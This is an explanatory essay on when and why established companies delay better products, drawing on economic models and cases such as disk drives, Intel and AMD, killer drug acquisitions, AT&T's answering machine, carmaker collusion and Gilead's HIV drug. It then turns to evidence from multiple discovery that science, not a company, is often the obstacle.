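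The more sales a new product would take from the old one, the longer it pays to wait. If this made each month of delay worth 6, even the company with a finished product could wait while the monthly risk was below about 6.7%. In practice nobody knows the risk this precisely, and a manager who thinks a rival is a year away may be wrong.

### Competing with its own past sales

A phone or a washing machine keeps working after it is sold, so its maker competes with its own earlier products. Ronald Coase drew attention to this problem in 1972. Once a company has sold a durable product, it has less reason to protect that product's value, and customers who expect the value to fall will pay less for it. Waldman (2004), in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, thinks companies can often solve the problem for prices through contracts or reputation, but that it is much harder for them to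 make binding promises about research and new models.

Waldman (1996), in *Planned Obsolescence and the R&D Decision*, shows that a monopolist that sells its product has an incentive to do research that makes its old units obsolete, even though this lowers its total profits. It would earn more if it could convince today's buyers that no better model was coming soon. But once they have bought, the obvious way to sell to them again is to offer a better model.

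Fishman and Rob (2000), in *Product Innovation by a Durable-Good Monopoly*, found that a monopolist introduces new models more slowly than would be best for society, unless it can shorten its products' lives or offer discounts to repeat customers. This is compatible with Waldman's finding, because Waldman compares the company's research with what would maximise its own profits. A company might well innovate faster than is best for its profits and still more slowly than is best for society.

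The arithmetic in Fishman and Rob (1997), in *Product Durability and Innovations*, helps to explain the slowness. A customer who already owns a working model will pay only for the improvement, and only until the next model arrives. If the improvement is worth *g* a year, the next model is due in *t* years and the interest rate is *r*, the most the customer will pay is

*g × (1 − e^(−rt)) / r*

Suppose an improvement is worth 10 a year, a new model comes out every two years, and interest is 10%. Later models build on this one, so the improvement lasts indefinitely and has a present value of 100. The seller collects only the first two years' value, about 18, which is less than a fifth of the benefit.

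Renting removes much of this problem, because customers have no old model to keep using. According to Fishman and Rob, a monopolist that rents out its product innovates at the best rate for society. When two firms rent out their products, however, each fears that the other will release a new model first, so new models come too often. Selling the products instead slows releases to a more efficient rate. The way a company charges can therefore affect how quickly it innovates. Customers who subscribe to software, including most AI models, are like renters in that they have no older copy of their own to keep using.

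Past sales can also lead a monopolist to improve its products faster than a competitive industry would. Computer processors rarely wear out, so their makers must improve them to sell to existing owners. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimate that Intel's processors would have improved slightly faster without AMD, its main rival, because Intel would have earned more on each upgrade. They add that the result would reverse if enough customers were buying for the first time.

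### A better product, ready to sell

Most of these models are about research, but *Delayed Product Introduction* (Hui and Wang, 2005) deals more directly with the popular suspicion that companies hold back better products. In its model, a monopolist receives a better technology from outside, at no cost, and decides whether to sell it immediately, later or never. The monopolist sometimes delays, and is more likely to when the improvement is small and the products don't last long.

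Suppose an old product is worth 8 a year to its owner and a new one 10. Both last three years, and money received a year later is worth 10% less. Every customer bought the old product in the first year. In the second year, three years of using the new product are worth 27.1, but the old one still has two years left, worth 15.2, so the customer will pay at most 11.9 to replace it. In the third year, the old product has only one year left, worth 8, so the customer will pay up to 19.1. That is worth 17.2 to the company in the second year, so it does better by waiting.

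A large improvement changes the answer. If the old product were worth only 2 a year, customers would pay 23.3 in the second year. Waiting would bring in the equivalent of 22.6, so the company would launch at once. When it can offer upgrade discounts, Hui and Wang show that it delays if

*q > 1 − δⁿ*

Here *q* is the quality of the old product as a fraction of the new one's, *n* is how many periods each product lasts, and *δ* is the value today of 1 received one period later. If a period is one year and *δ* is 0.9, a company whose products last three years delays the new one if the old one is more than about 27% as good. For products that last ten years, the threshold is about 65%.

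Phones fit these conditions fairly well, since they improve a little each year and last only a few years. But the model leaves out rivals, who could sell the better phone in the second year. It also includes only one new product, so delay is profitable partly because it spreads two products over a longer time. A company that expected another improvement the following year would probably gain less from waiting. When the company offers upgrade discounts, delay is efficient, because launching earlier would make customers throw away something that still works.

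The value of a program may also depend on how many other people use it. Ellison and Fudenberg's *The neo-Luddite's lament* (2000) shows how a monopolist might release too many upgrades when people with the old version can't open files made with the new one. Hahn and Kim's *R&D Investment, Planned Obsolescence, and Network Effects* finds that a monopolist may instead invest too little in new products if these network effects are strong.

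### How much competition is best?

Although rivals may discourage a company from waiting, Philippe Aghion and colleagues argued in 2005 that innovation first rises with competition and then falls, a pattern known as the *inverted U*.

Suppose two companies with equally good products earn 50 each, and either would earn 80 if it pulled ahead. Pulling ahead is then worth 30. If fiercer competition cut those earnings to 10 and 60, pulling ahead would be worth 50. But for a company that has fallen behind and earns nothing, the value of catching up would drop from 50 to 10. Fiercer competition therefore encourages level companies to improve their products and discourages those that are behind. At high levels of competition, more industries have a clear leader, so the discouragement becomes the larger effect.

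Goettler and Gordon describe the evidence for the inverted U, from patents and profit margins in British industries, as suggestive. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, since a company can patent a product in order to shelve it. Competition and innovation also affect each other, because a successful inventor may end up with a monopoly. Gilbert reviewed other studies and found some evidence that competition promotes new products, but little that monopoly does. The inverted U is probably best read as a warning that adding rivals won't always help. It doesn't show how many rivals would be ideal in a particular industry.

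### What makes withholding likely

The most important condition is that no rival is close to launching the better product. Several small competitors that are years from launching it put less pressure on an incumbent than one company that could launch it next month. Even when a rival is close, the incumbent may choose to respond late. *Disruptive Timing* models an incumbent that would lose much of what it has learned about its old technology if it switched to a new one. In the model, the incumbent sometimes does best to let a newcomer take some of its customers while the new technology is immature, then switch once the technology has improved. The newcomer may hold back too, because entering later can make it harder for the incumbent to justify a response.

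A company may pause its research without trying to withhold anything. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study competitors who learn the results of their research only after a delay. These competitors alternate between periods of falling investment and complete breaks, even though each risks losing the race. An outsider could easily mistake such a break for a decision to stop improving the product.

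Holding back a better product can also pay when it would heavily cannibalise sales of the company's existing one. The loss is greatest when the old product is very profitable and the new one appeals to the same customers. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) concluded that cannibalisation outweighed a strong motive to preempt rivals among makers of computer disk drives. Companies can reduce the loss by keeping both products on sale or by offering discounts to existing owners.

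Secrecy makes withholding safer. Arrow noted that using an invention productively is bound to reveal at least part of it, so a launch may show competitors what to copy. If they would copy it within months, the new product is worth less than 130 and the incumbent has less reason to launch. Keeping the invention secret gives competitors nothing to copy, but they may be keeping secrets as well. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that weaker patent rights reduce competition between researching firms and lead them to postpone patenting. They estimate that society gains from this, so a longer wait isn't necessarily a loss to the public.

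Collusion could make withholding pay even among close rivals. Suppose two equal companies each earn 50 from their old products, and launching a better one costs 20. If both launch, competition leaves each with 35 after that cost. If only one launches, it earns 70 after the cost and the other earns 20. Each does better by launching, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both launch. If they agreed to wait and both kept to it, each would earn 50 instead of 35.

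An agreement to wait would thus be worth 15 to each company, but either could gain 20 by breaking it. The agreement can last only if each company expects the other to notice a breach quickly and respond in a way that costs the company that broke it more than 20. Such an agreement is hard to sustain when companies develop products in secret, and harder still when there are many companies or when a newcomer outside the agreement can launch the product.

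## How much have established firms slowed technology down?

Theory can identify when an incumbent would gain by holding a technology back, but not how long actual delays have lasted. To estimate their length, economists usually fit a model to an industry's history, then rerun it without one motive or one competitor. They also compare projects or patents that an incumbent controlled with similar ones that it didn't. Lawsuits and company archives can reveal what managers intended, but they rarely show how much sooner a product could have gone on sale.

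### Late to smaller disk drives

Computer disk drives shrank several times between the 1970s and the 1990s, and each new size brought new manufacturers into the business. Igami found that only about half of the established manufacturers ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. He studied one change in detail, from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers, using yearly records of the world's manufacturers from 1981 to 1998.

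In his model, an established manufacturer decides every year whether to leave the business, carry on as before or pay to start making the new drives. Igami split each of these manufacturers into two imaginary companies to measure the effect of cannibalisation. The company that could make the new drives ignored sales of the old ones, and it adopted much more readily. In the published version, Igami concludes that cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and newcomers. If the same share applies to the two-year lag, cannibalisation delayed the incumbents that did adopt by a little over a year.

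Fear of rivals, by contrast, narrowed the gap. In a 2013 draft, Igami estimated that it would have been 59% wider if companies had ignored how their decisions would affect their rivals. The incumbents in the model were most likely to adopt around 1988, when each had a 37% chance of doing so within the year. The chance then fell to 1%, because about a dozen companies were already making the new drives and one more could not expect to recover its costs. Some incumbents that seemed to be resisting the new technology had probably just missed the period when adopting it would have been profitable.

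Newcomers were already selling 3.5-inch drives, so customers did not have to wait for the incumbents, though the incumbents' lateness probably meant higher prices and less choice for a while. Igami also notes that manufacturers widely shared the industry's plans for future products, so his study takes the idea of the smaller drives as given and examines who brought them to market and when.

Faster innovation would not necessarily have left society better off, either. Igami's draft simulates an industry in which one company holds a broad patent on the new drives that everyone knows about in advance. Customers would have gained about $110 billion from the industry by 1998 instead of $128 billion. But companies would have spent far less duplicating each other's work, and the total benefit to society over those years would have been almost the same.

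### Why incumbents fall behind

The disk-drive industry also gave rise to the best-known theory of why established companies lose their lead. In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), Christensen argued that the leading manufacturers worked hard on better components because their biggest customers wanted them. At first, smaller drives suited only new and minor markets, which the leaders left to newcomers. The small drives improved until they could also serve the main markets, and most of the large companies that had founded the industry had to leave it. Christensen later called this pattern *disruptive innovation* and applied it to many other industries in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997).

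According to this theory, incumbents can delay a technology without trying to suppress it. Christensen checked whether incumbents' engineers had become stuck in an old way of designing drives, and found no statistically significant difference between incumbents and newcomers in how well they used the same components. Igami's draft estimates that incumbents could adopt the new drives for less than half of what it cost newcomers, although most of the newcomers' cost may have been the cost of entering the business. Both conclude that incumbents could have moved sooner. Christensen thinks they were listening to their current customers, while Igami thinks they were protecting their current sales. Igami's model doesn't represent Christensen's explanation separately, so it can't rule that explanation out.

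The historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's theory in *The New Yorker* in 2014. She pointed out that Seagate, one of the companies that new drives had supposedly defeated, was the largest in the industry the year his book appeared. Christensen had already written in 1993 that Seagate saved itself by buying another company's disk-drive business in 1989. The purchase explains Seagate's survival, but it also shows that a rich incumbent can be late to a new technology and still recover.

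Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory more widely in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015) by asking experts about 77 of Christensen's examples. In a later account for EIX, an online publication about entrepreneurship, they report that the experts disagreed with his interpretation of most of them. In nearly 80% of the cases, established companies had never improved their products beyond what mainstream customers wanted, although the theory says they do. In almost 40%, no disruptive newcomer displaced them. Only seven cases fitted every part of the theory.

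The experts also thought that incumbents in almost 40% of the cases lacked the capabilities to respond, as postal services did when email arrived. A company can't withhold a product it is unable to build, so the fall of an established company is poor evidence that it was holding back a better one.

Established companies also introduce many new technologies. *The Incumbent's Curse?* (Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis, 2000) traces the origins of 64 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. Newcomers and small companies introduced slightly more of them over the whole period, but incumbents and large companies introduced most of those launched since the Second World War. A count of launches can't show whether any came late, but it makes it hard to argue that incumbents usually refuse to replace their own products.

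### Intel with and without AMD

Goettler and Gordon estimate that Intel would have improved its processors slightly faster without AMD. They reached this estimate by removing AMD from a model of the industry from 1993 to 2004. In the full model, the two companies set prices and invest in research, while customers decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better and cheaper.

Without AMD, Intel would have improved its products 4.2% faster, so an improvement that took 24 months would have taken about 23. Intel would also have charged more, and customers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year.

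An effect of 4.2% is small enough that different assumptions could probably reverse it. The safest reading is that AMD had little influence on the pace of progress in either direction. AMD mainly affected prices. Customers who think a dominant company treats them badly may be right, even if its technology improves about as fast as it would under competition.

### Buying a rival's project to close it

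An established firm that fears a rival's product can buy the project and stop it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) gives the example of Questcor, an American drug company with a monopoly on one type of hormone drug. Its product, Acthar, treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, but did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, argued that the purchase had blocked a challenge to the monopoly.

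To find out how common this is, Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across two and a half decades. They called an acquired project "overlapping" if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same type of condition in the same way. After the purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than acquired projects that did not overlap. Before the purchase, the two groups had developed at about the same rate, so buyers do not seem to have been choosing projects that were already failing.

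The difference appeared mainly when few drugs competed in the market and the buyer's own patent had a long time left to run. These were the cases where the buyer had most to lose. Overlapping purchases, unlike others, also clustered just below the price at which companies must notify the FTC.

The evidence weakens two innocent explanations for closing the projects. One is that buyers kept a target's most promising drug and dropped the rest, but Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern among targets that had only one drug. The other is that buyers wanted the target's scientists for other work, but only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they did not become more productive there. These findings don't prove what any particular manager intended, but together they make a fairly strong case that some buyers were removing competitors.

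Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. If these had not harmed development, the industry's overall rate of developing drug projects would be more than 4% higher. The buyers usually stopped projects immediately and for good, and the researchers found no sign of buyers deliberately slowing them down.

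Most projects fail anyway, so a 4% loss of projects isn't a 4% loss of medicines. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban, 2026), a Californian lawsuit about HIV drugs, neither side disputed that only about one in eight candidates entering clinical trials wins approval. The hope of selling to a large company may also encourage people to start drug companies, which would make up for some of the loss. But a patient whose disease has only one treatment may lose a great deal when a single project closes.

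Killer acquisitions seem to be less of a problem among technology companies, though the evidence is less direct. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) examined more than 1,000 purchases of start-ups by Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Patenting in the affected areas of technology was usually rising before a purchase and generally kept rising afterwards. Later inventors, including those at other companies, also cited the acquired patents more often than comparable ones.

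The increase in citations was smaller when the buyer kept more of the start-up's employees, which suggests that those who left helped spread useful ideas. But most of the start-ups had no patents, so this method would miss a buyer that closed a promising app. Ederer and colleagues accept that individual killer acquisitions may have happened. Their results are mainly evidence against the idea that these companies buy start-ups to stop whole lines of research.

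### Patents that others could not use

Patents can slow other inventors down even when firms hide nothing. In 1956 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared inventions that built on these patents with inventions that built on closely matched patents belonging to others. Free licensing led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that follow-on innovation rose by 17%, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies.

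AT&T had little reason to suppress most of this work, since much of it was in industries where AT&T did not compete. Having to negotiate and pay for a licence had apparently been enough to put people off. Free patents made no such difference in telecommunications, because AT&T still ran the network and bought its equipment mainly from its own manufacturing company, so an outsider with a better switch or telephone had hardly anyone to sell it to. AT&T's control of the market probably held back telecommunications more than its patents did. After a court settlement broke up the Bell System in 1984, American patenting in telecommunications increased, and the rise came from companies unconnected with Bell.

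People who suspect suppression often cite the many patents that companies never use. *Inventors and Invention Processes in Europe* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2007) surveyed the inventors of about 9,000 European patents and found that just over a third were not in use. Roughly half of these were meant to block competitors, and the rest were simply idle.

An unused patent is weak evidence of a suppressed product. Many companies patent variations on something they already sell so that rivals can't copy it closely, and the variations may be no better than the original. Others patent ideas that turn out to be worthless. In *Worthless Patents* (2005), Kimberly Moore found that owners had let more than half of a group of American patents lapse early rather than pay the renewal fees. A company would presumably pay those fees to keep a valuable invention away from its rivals.

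Patents are also a poor way to keep an invention secret, because the owner has to publish a description of it, and after about twenty years anyone may use it. If a company had patented a greatly improved battery in 1990 and then kept it off the market, engineers would have had decades to read how it worked and would now be free to build it.

### AT&T and the answering machine

The clearest case of a company shelving a working invention comes from AT&T. The historian Mark Clark describes it in *Suppressing Innovation* (1993), using the company's records. By 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Labs, had built a telephone answering machine that recorded messages on magnetic tape. AT&T's managers decided not to sell it because they feared people would use the telephone less for business deals and private matters if they knew somebody might be recording the conversation.

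American customers could not readily buy an answering machine until around 1950, a delay of about fifteen years. AT&T's decision was not the only cause, since the Second World War took up several of those years and early machines would have been bulky and expensive. But AT&T could still prevent competitors from selling answering machines, because it controlled what people could connect to its telephone lines.

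AT&T had much less power over magnetic recording in general. The German company AEG showed a tape recorder to the public in 1935, and German engineers then improved it considerably. Americans learned from captured machines after the war and soon sold their own recorders. AT&T's decision probably slowed the American work, but the technology continued to advance elsewhere.

This is also an unusual example of cannibalisation, because AT&T was worried about losing telephone calls, a far larger business, and had no older answering machine to protect. A company's existing sales can therefore discourage it from launching a product that doesn't look like a replacement for anything it sells.

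### Carmakers and cleaner engines

Car manufacturers may have slowed progress by agreement. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution. The companies had agreed to share their patents on such equipment, which left each with little to gain from being first.

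The specific delays in the complaint were short. The department alleged that the carmakers could have fitted all 1962 models with a device to reduce crankcase fumes, but agreed to wait until 1963 outside California. It also alleged that they agreed to tell California officials that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices from outside suppliers and required controls on 1966 models. The carmakers then met the earlier date with their own systems.

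The carmakers' sudden ability to meet the 1966 date is good evidence that 1967 was not a technical limit. A conspiracy may not explain the whole difference, since engineers also work faster when a government sets a deadline and rivals are ready to take their place. The companies settled later in 1969 without a trial or admitting anything, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. They had to promise not to make such agreements in future.

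In the more recent case, the European Commission found in July 2021 that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had colluded from 2009 to 2014 on cleaning the exhaust of diesel cars, and the companies admitted it. The cars injected a liquid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and they reassured one another that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required.

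BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen all acknowledged taking part. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the arrangement. The collusion lasted about five years, but that does not mean it delayed the technology by five years. The Commission did not estimate how much cleaner the cars would have been without the collusion, and a competitor might have decided on its own that buyers would not pay for a larger tank. The case proves that companies with a better technology sometimes agree not to compete on it.

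### Gilead's second HIV drug

HIV drugs made by the American company Gilead are the subject of a dispute, but the timeline is well documented. In October 2001 Gilead won approval for the first medicine based on a compound known as TDF. A month later it applied to test a related compound, TAF, in people. It ran a 14-day trial with 30 patients, 20 of whom received TAF, and announced in 2004 that it had stopped developing the compound. Gilead resumed work in 2010 and won approval for TAF in November 2015.

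According to Stempel's *California Supreme Court Rules for Gilead* (2026), about 24,000 patients later made claims against the company. They allege that TDF damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth and that TAF would not have. As Groban explains in the court's opinion, they also allege that Gilead knew TAF was safer and delayed it to earn as much as possible from both drugs. TAF reached the market two years before the TDF patent was due to expire, in time for Gilead to move patients to the new drug before cheap copies of the old one appeared.

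Gilead disputes this. It argues that the small trial did not show TAF to be better than TDF, and that the company would have gone ahead if the trial had. A superior drug could have attracted new patients and brought in an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013, whereas an equally good one would only have taken sales from TDF. Gilead says it returned to TAF because people with HIV were living longer, which made TDF's rare effects on bones and kidneys more important.

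Cannibalisation is part of both accounts. If TAF had seemed much better than TDF in 2004, Gilead would have had a good commercial reason to continue developing it, even at the expense of TDF. If it seemed only slightly better, Gilead had little to gain, but a company with no existing drug might still have developed it. The main disagreement is about how good TAF looked in 2004, which a two-week trial with 30 patients could not settle.

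The patients say that TAF could have been on sale by 2006. To do that, it would have had to move about as fast as TDF, which took roughly four and a half years from the application for human trials to approval. After 2010, TAF took more than five years. At that speed, an uninterrupted programme would have finished in about 2009. The pause therefore delayed TAF by between six and nine years, assuming that the large trials would have succeeded as they eventually did.

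TAF was still unfinished in 2004. Even the patients concede that the evidence was too thin for regulators to approve it, and Gilead had estimated that completing the work would cost about $100 million. In the terms used for other technologies, Gilead slowed its laboratory frontier rather than lengthening the delay between finishing a product and releasing it.

No court has found that Gilead delayed the drug for profit. On August 3, 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled 6–1 for the company and ordered the negligence claims dismissed. It decided that a drug company has no legal duty to its patients to keep developing such an alternative when the drug they are taking isn't defective. Groban warned in his opinion that such a duty could lead companies to avoid testing backup drugs, or to postpone a useful first drug until they had explored every possible second one. Justice Evans dissented,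 arguing that a trial should determine what Gilead knew.

Other patients sued in federal court. Fierce Pharma's *Gilead forks over $40M to settle thousands of claims* reports a proposed settlement with about 2,625 of them. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so the payment does not show why development stopped.

### How long the delays last

Incumbents have typically delayed particular products by one to ten years. AT&T delayed the answering machine for longer, but it could keep competing devices off its network, a power few companies have. Most delays end when the company loses its control, as when a patent nears expiry, a newcomer enters the market, or a government approves a competitor's device.

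To hold back a whole field for decades, a company would have to control every promising route to the technology, in every country. AT&T could not do this with magnetic recording even though it dominated American telephones. A drug company can close a project permanently, but other researchers can usually try other treatments for the disease.

These cases may understate how often companies suppress inventions, because a company that did so completely would leave no lawsuit and perhaps no record. They may also overstate how long suppression usually lasts, because historians and lawyers are drawn to the most striking examples. Studies of whole industries avoid the second problem, and their estimates are small: a loss of about 4% of drug development and a change of about 4% in the pace of processor improvement.

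Neither kind of evidence includes projects that nobody started. If engineers avoided telephone equipment because AT&T was the only serious customer, they left no prototypes for historians to find. Such losses could continue for as long as the monopoly did, which in telecommunications was most of a century.

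## What shows that science, and not a company, is the obstacle?

A company can stop its own engineers from developing a product, but it can't easily stop outsiders from having the same idea. If a technology is ready to be built and one company is withholding it, someone else should soon build it. If a necessary component is missing, everyone should fail until it becomes available, and then several people should succeed at about the same time. There are many historical examples of this second pattern.

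### Counting multiple discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 260 examples, which he called *multiples*. His definition was broader, and in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) it includes cases where a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery that someone else made years before.

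Merton thought that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one person makes them independently, so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, part of his evidence was that the physicist Henry Cavendish died in 1810 leaving many discoveries that nobody else knew about, and that other people made them anyway.

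In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) argues that nearly all the famous inventions he reviews, from the steam engine to the laser, had several inventors or grew gradually out of other people's work. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Lemley also cites research suggesting that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against people who came up with the invention themselves rather than copying it.

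In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson object that none of Lemley's examples they checked was nearly simultaneous. Lemley presents the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss as a rival of the Wright brothers in the race to fly, but Curtiss entered the field only in 1906, more than two years after their first flight. Lemley defended his account in *Lemley Responds* (2011). A gap of two or three years matters to patent lawyers for good reason, but it matters less for the pace of progress. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906, so without the Wrights people might have waited a few more years for an aeroplane. The wait could have been longer, because French builders had already heard about the Wrights' gliders.

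Lists of examples can't show how common multiples are, because they leave out inventions made only once. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, instead started with about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 (55%), he found at least two plausible efforts, counting written descriptions with a workable mechanism, serious attempts to build the invention, and successes. For 72 (38%), at least two efforts succeeded or came close. He tried to exclude copies, such as the vulcanised rubber that Thomas Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

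Ordinary research has much less duplication. Clancy reviews several studies in *How common is independent discovery?* and estimates that scientists get beaten to a result on about 2 or 3% of projects. Michaël Bikard searched the biomedical literature for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets, which suggests both report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs, many printed back to back in the same journal issue. Clancy warns against turning this count into a rate, because the method works only for papers with enough citations.

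The difference between major and minor ideas affects how long a company could keep one to itself. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is *p* each year, the chance that nobody has made it after *n* years is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If a discovery has a 2 or 3% chance of being made each year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody makes it within twenty years. Clancy suggests that the yearly chance for an important idea might be more like 10%, which would leave a 12% chance that nobody finds it in twenty years. The 10% is an illustration, but there is good evidence that promising problems attract more people. In one database of protein structures, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. At 10% a year, a company hiding an important discovery would more likely than not lose its lead within seven years, while a small improvement to a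 phone camera might stay secret for much longer.

### The electric lamp

The lack of a good vacuum pump delayed the electric lamp. An incandescent lamp sends a current through a thin strip, the filament, until it glows. In air the filament quickly burns away, so the bulb needs a vacuum. The English chemist Joseph Swan was making filaments from carbonised paper by 1860, but the pumps of the time left so much air in the bulb that his lamps soon failed, and he put the work aside.

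In 1865 Hermann Sprengel invented a pump that used falling mercury to carry air out of a vessel, and it eventually gave experimenters a much better vacuum. Swan returned to his lamp in the 1870s and demonstrated a working one early in 1879. Thomas Edison had one in the United States that October. As Lemley points out, the US Supreme Court later noted that people in various countries had been working on such lamps in the 1870s.

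Howells and Katznelson deny that anyone matched Edison. They compare his lamp with an American one by William Sawyer and Albon Man, which lasted a few hours, about a hundredth as long as Edison's. Swan is a better comparison, and his position in Britain was strong enough that Edison merged his business there with Swan's.

Nineteen years passed between Joseph Swan's early electric lamps and his successful one because inventors needed a better vacuum pump and customers needed cheaper electricity, which depended on the better generators that appeared around 1870. Gas companies had good reason to dislike electric light, but they didn't cause the delay.

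### When the market sets the date

When several inventors succeed at the same time, it shows that no single company was decisive, but it doesn't prove that science determined the timing. They may all have started work at the same time because a market had opened or someone was offering money. Lemley lists new demand as a cause of simultaneous invention, along with cheaper components and shared knowledge.

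Demand probably helped bring Bell and Gray to the telephone at the same time. Both had been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire at once, which would have saved telegraph companies a lot of money, and their telephones grew out of that work. Philipp Reis had already built a transmitter in 1860, so if telegraph companies had needed extra capacity sooner, somebody might have invented a good telephone before 1876.

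Competition can also lead two teams to finish at about the same time. In 2001 a public project and the company Celera published the human genome within two months of each other. Each knew about the other, and the public project had moved its schedule forward after Celera began its own effort. Competition changed the date, though neither team could have started without earlier advances in reading DNA.

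One way to separate science from demand is to look for people who wanted the invention earlier and failed to make it. Potter reports more than thirty attempts to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831. Patrick Bell, Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick then all produced one within about a decade. Farmers' demand may have grown over that time, but that doesn't explain the earlier failures.

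Wars provide another test, because they cut scientists off from one another. If existing knowledge made the next discovery inevitable, the two sides should have kept making the same discoveries. Clancy describes research showing that citations to enemy scientists fell by 85% during the First World War and that the two sides' work became less similar each year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

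Having the prerequisites doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. In discussing the word "inevitable", Merton noted that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many teams a problem needs. He warned that a funder who supports only one team, to avoid duplication, may get no discovery for some time. A company that cuts its research could also delay a discovery if few others are working on the problem.

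### Ideas that came late

Lists of multiples also leave out ideas that went unused for decades. Crawford (2022), who has written about why the bicycle took so long to arrive, says an invention won't happen if it isn't technically possible or has no market. Either obstacle can delay an idea for a very long time.

A lack of suitable materials delayed the transistor. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on one in 1926, but he probably never built it, and Potter thinks building it would almost certainly have been impossible with the materials of the time. Lilienfeld's design needed a very pure semiconductor with a clean surface. Bell Labs made a different kind of transistor work in 1947, after wartime radar research had greatly improved the available crystals. Lilienfeld's kind became practical only around 1960.

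The main obstacle to the optical telegraph was the lack of a customer. The telegraph was a chain of towers whose operators watched the next tower through a telescope and copied its signals. Telescopes existed by 1609, and Robert Hooke described such a telegraph to the Royal Society in 1684, but Claude Chappe's first long line, from Paris to Lille, did not open until 1794. It needed no discovery made after Hooke's time, but somebody had to pay for the towers and operators, and the French government was willing to because it was at war.

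No company was holding back either idea. But the optical telegraph was possible for a century before anyone built it, so a technology's late arrival doesn't prove that science was the obstacle.

### Fusion power

Fusion power has been slow for more than seventy years, even though no company has an existing fusion business to protect. A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. The fuel has to be hot and dense, and it has to keep its heat for long enough. In the 1950s the British engineer John Lawson worked out what combination would be enough. For the usual fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, physicists now often write the condition for a self-heating reaction as

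*n × T × τ > 3 × 10²¹*

Here *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, *T* is the temperature in units of about 12 million °C, and *τ* is roughly how many seconds the heat takes to leak away. At about 170 million °C and 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, the fuel must keep its heat for about two seconds.

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all began fusion research in secret. When they disclosed much of it at a conference in Geneva in 1958, they found that they had all tried similar magnetic devices and that the hot gas had escaped much faster than they had hoped. Ten years later Soviet scientists announced far better results from a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. British physicists took their own equipment to Moscow and confirmed the results in 1969, and laboratories elsewhere soon built tokamaks too.

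Fusion research has progressed slowly since then. In 1997 the European tokamak JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

Lack of money explains some of this. Under a 1976 American government plan, a demonstration reactor would be ready between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget, or possibly never at the lowest level of funding. Spending later fell below that level. ITER, a much larger international tokamak, grew out of a 1985 proposal, but its partners didn't choose a site until 2005. In 2024 its managers postponed experiments with the full fuel mixture to 2039.

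Fusion research would probably have progressed faster with more money and quicker decisions. But governments made most of those decisions, and an oil company that wanted to suppress fusion would have had to influence the governments in Moscow and Beijing as well as the one in Washington.

### Drugs per dollar

Medicine has had far more private money than fusion. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Companies in many countries compete to develop drugs, so a few managers withholding good ones couldn't explain a fall of that size.

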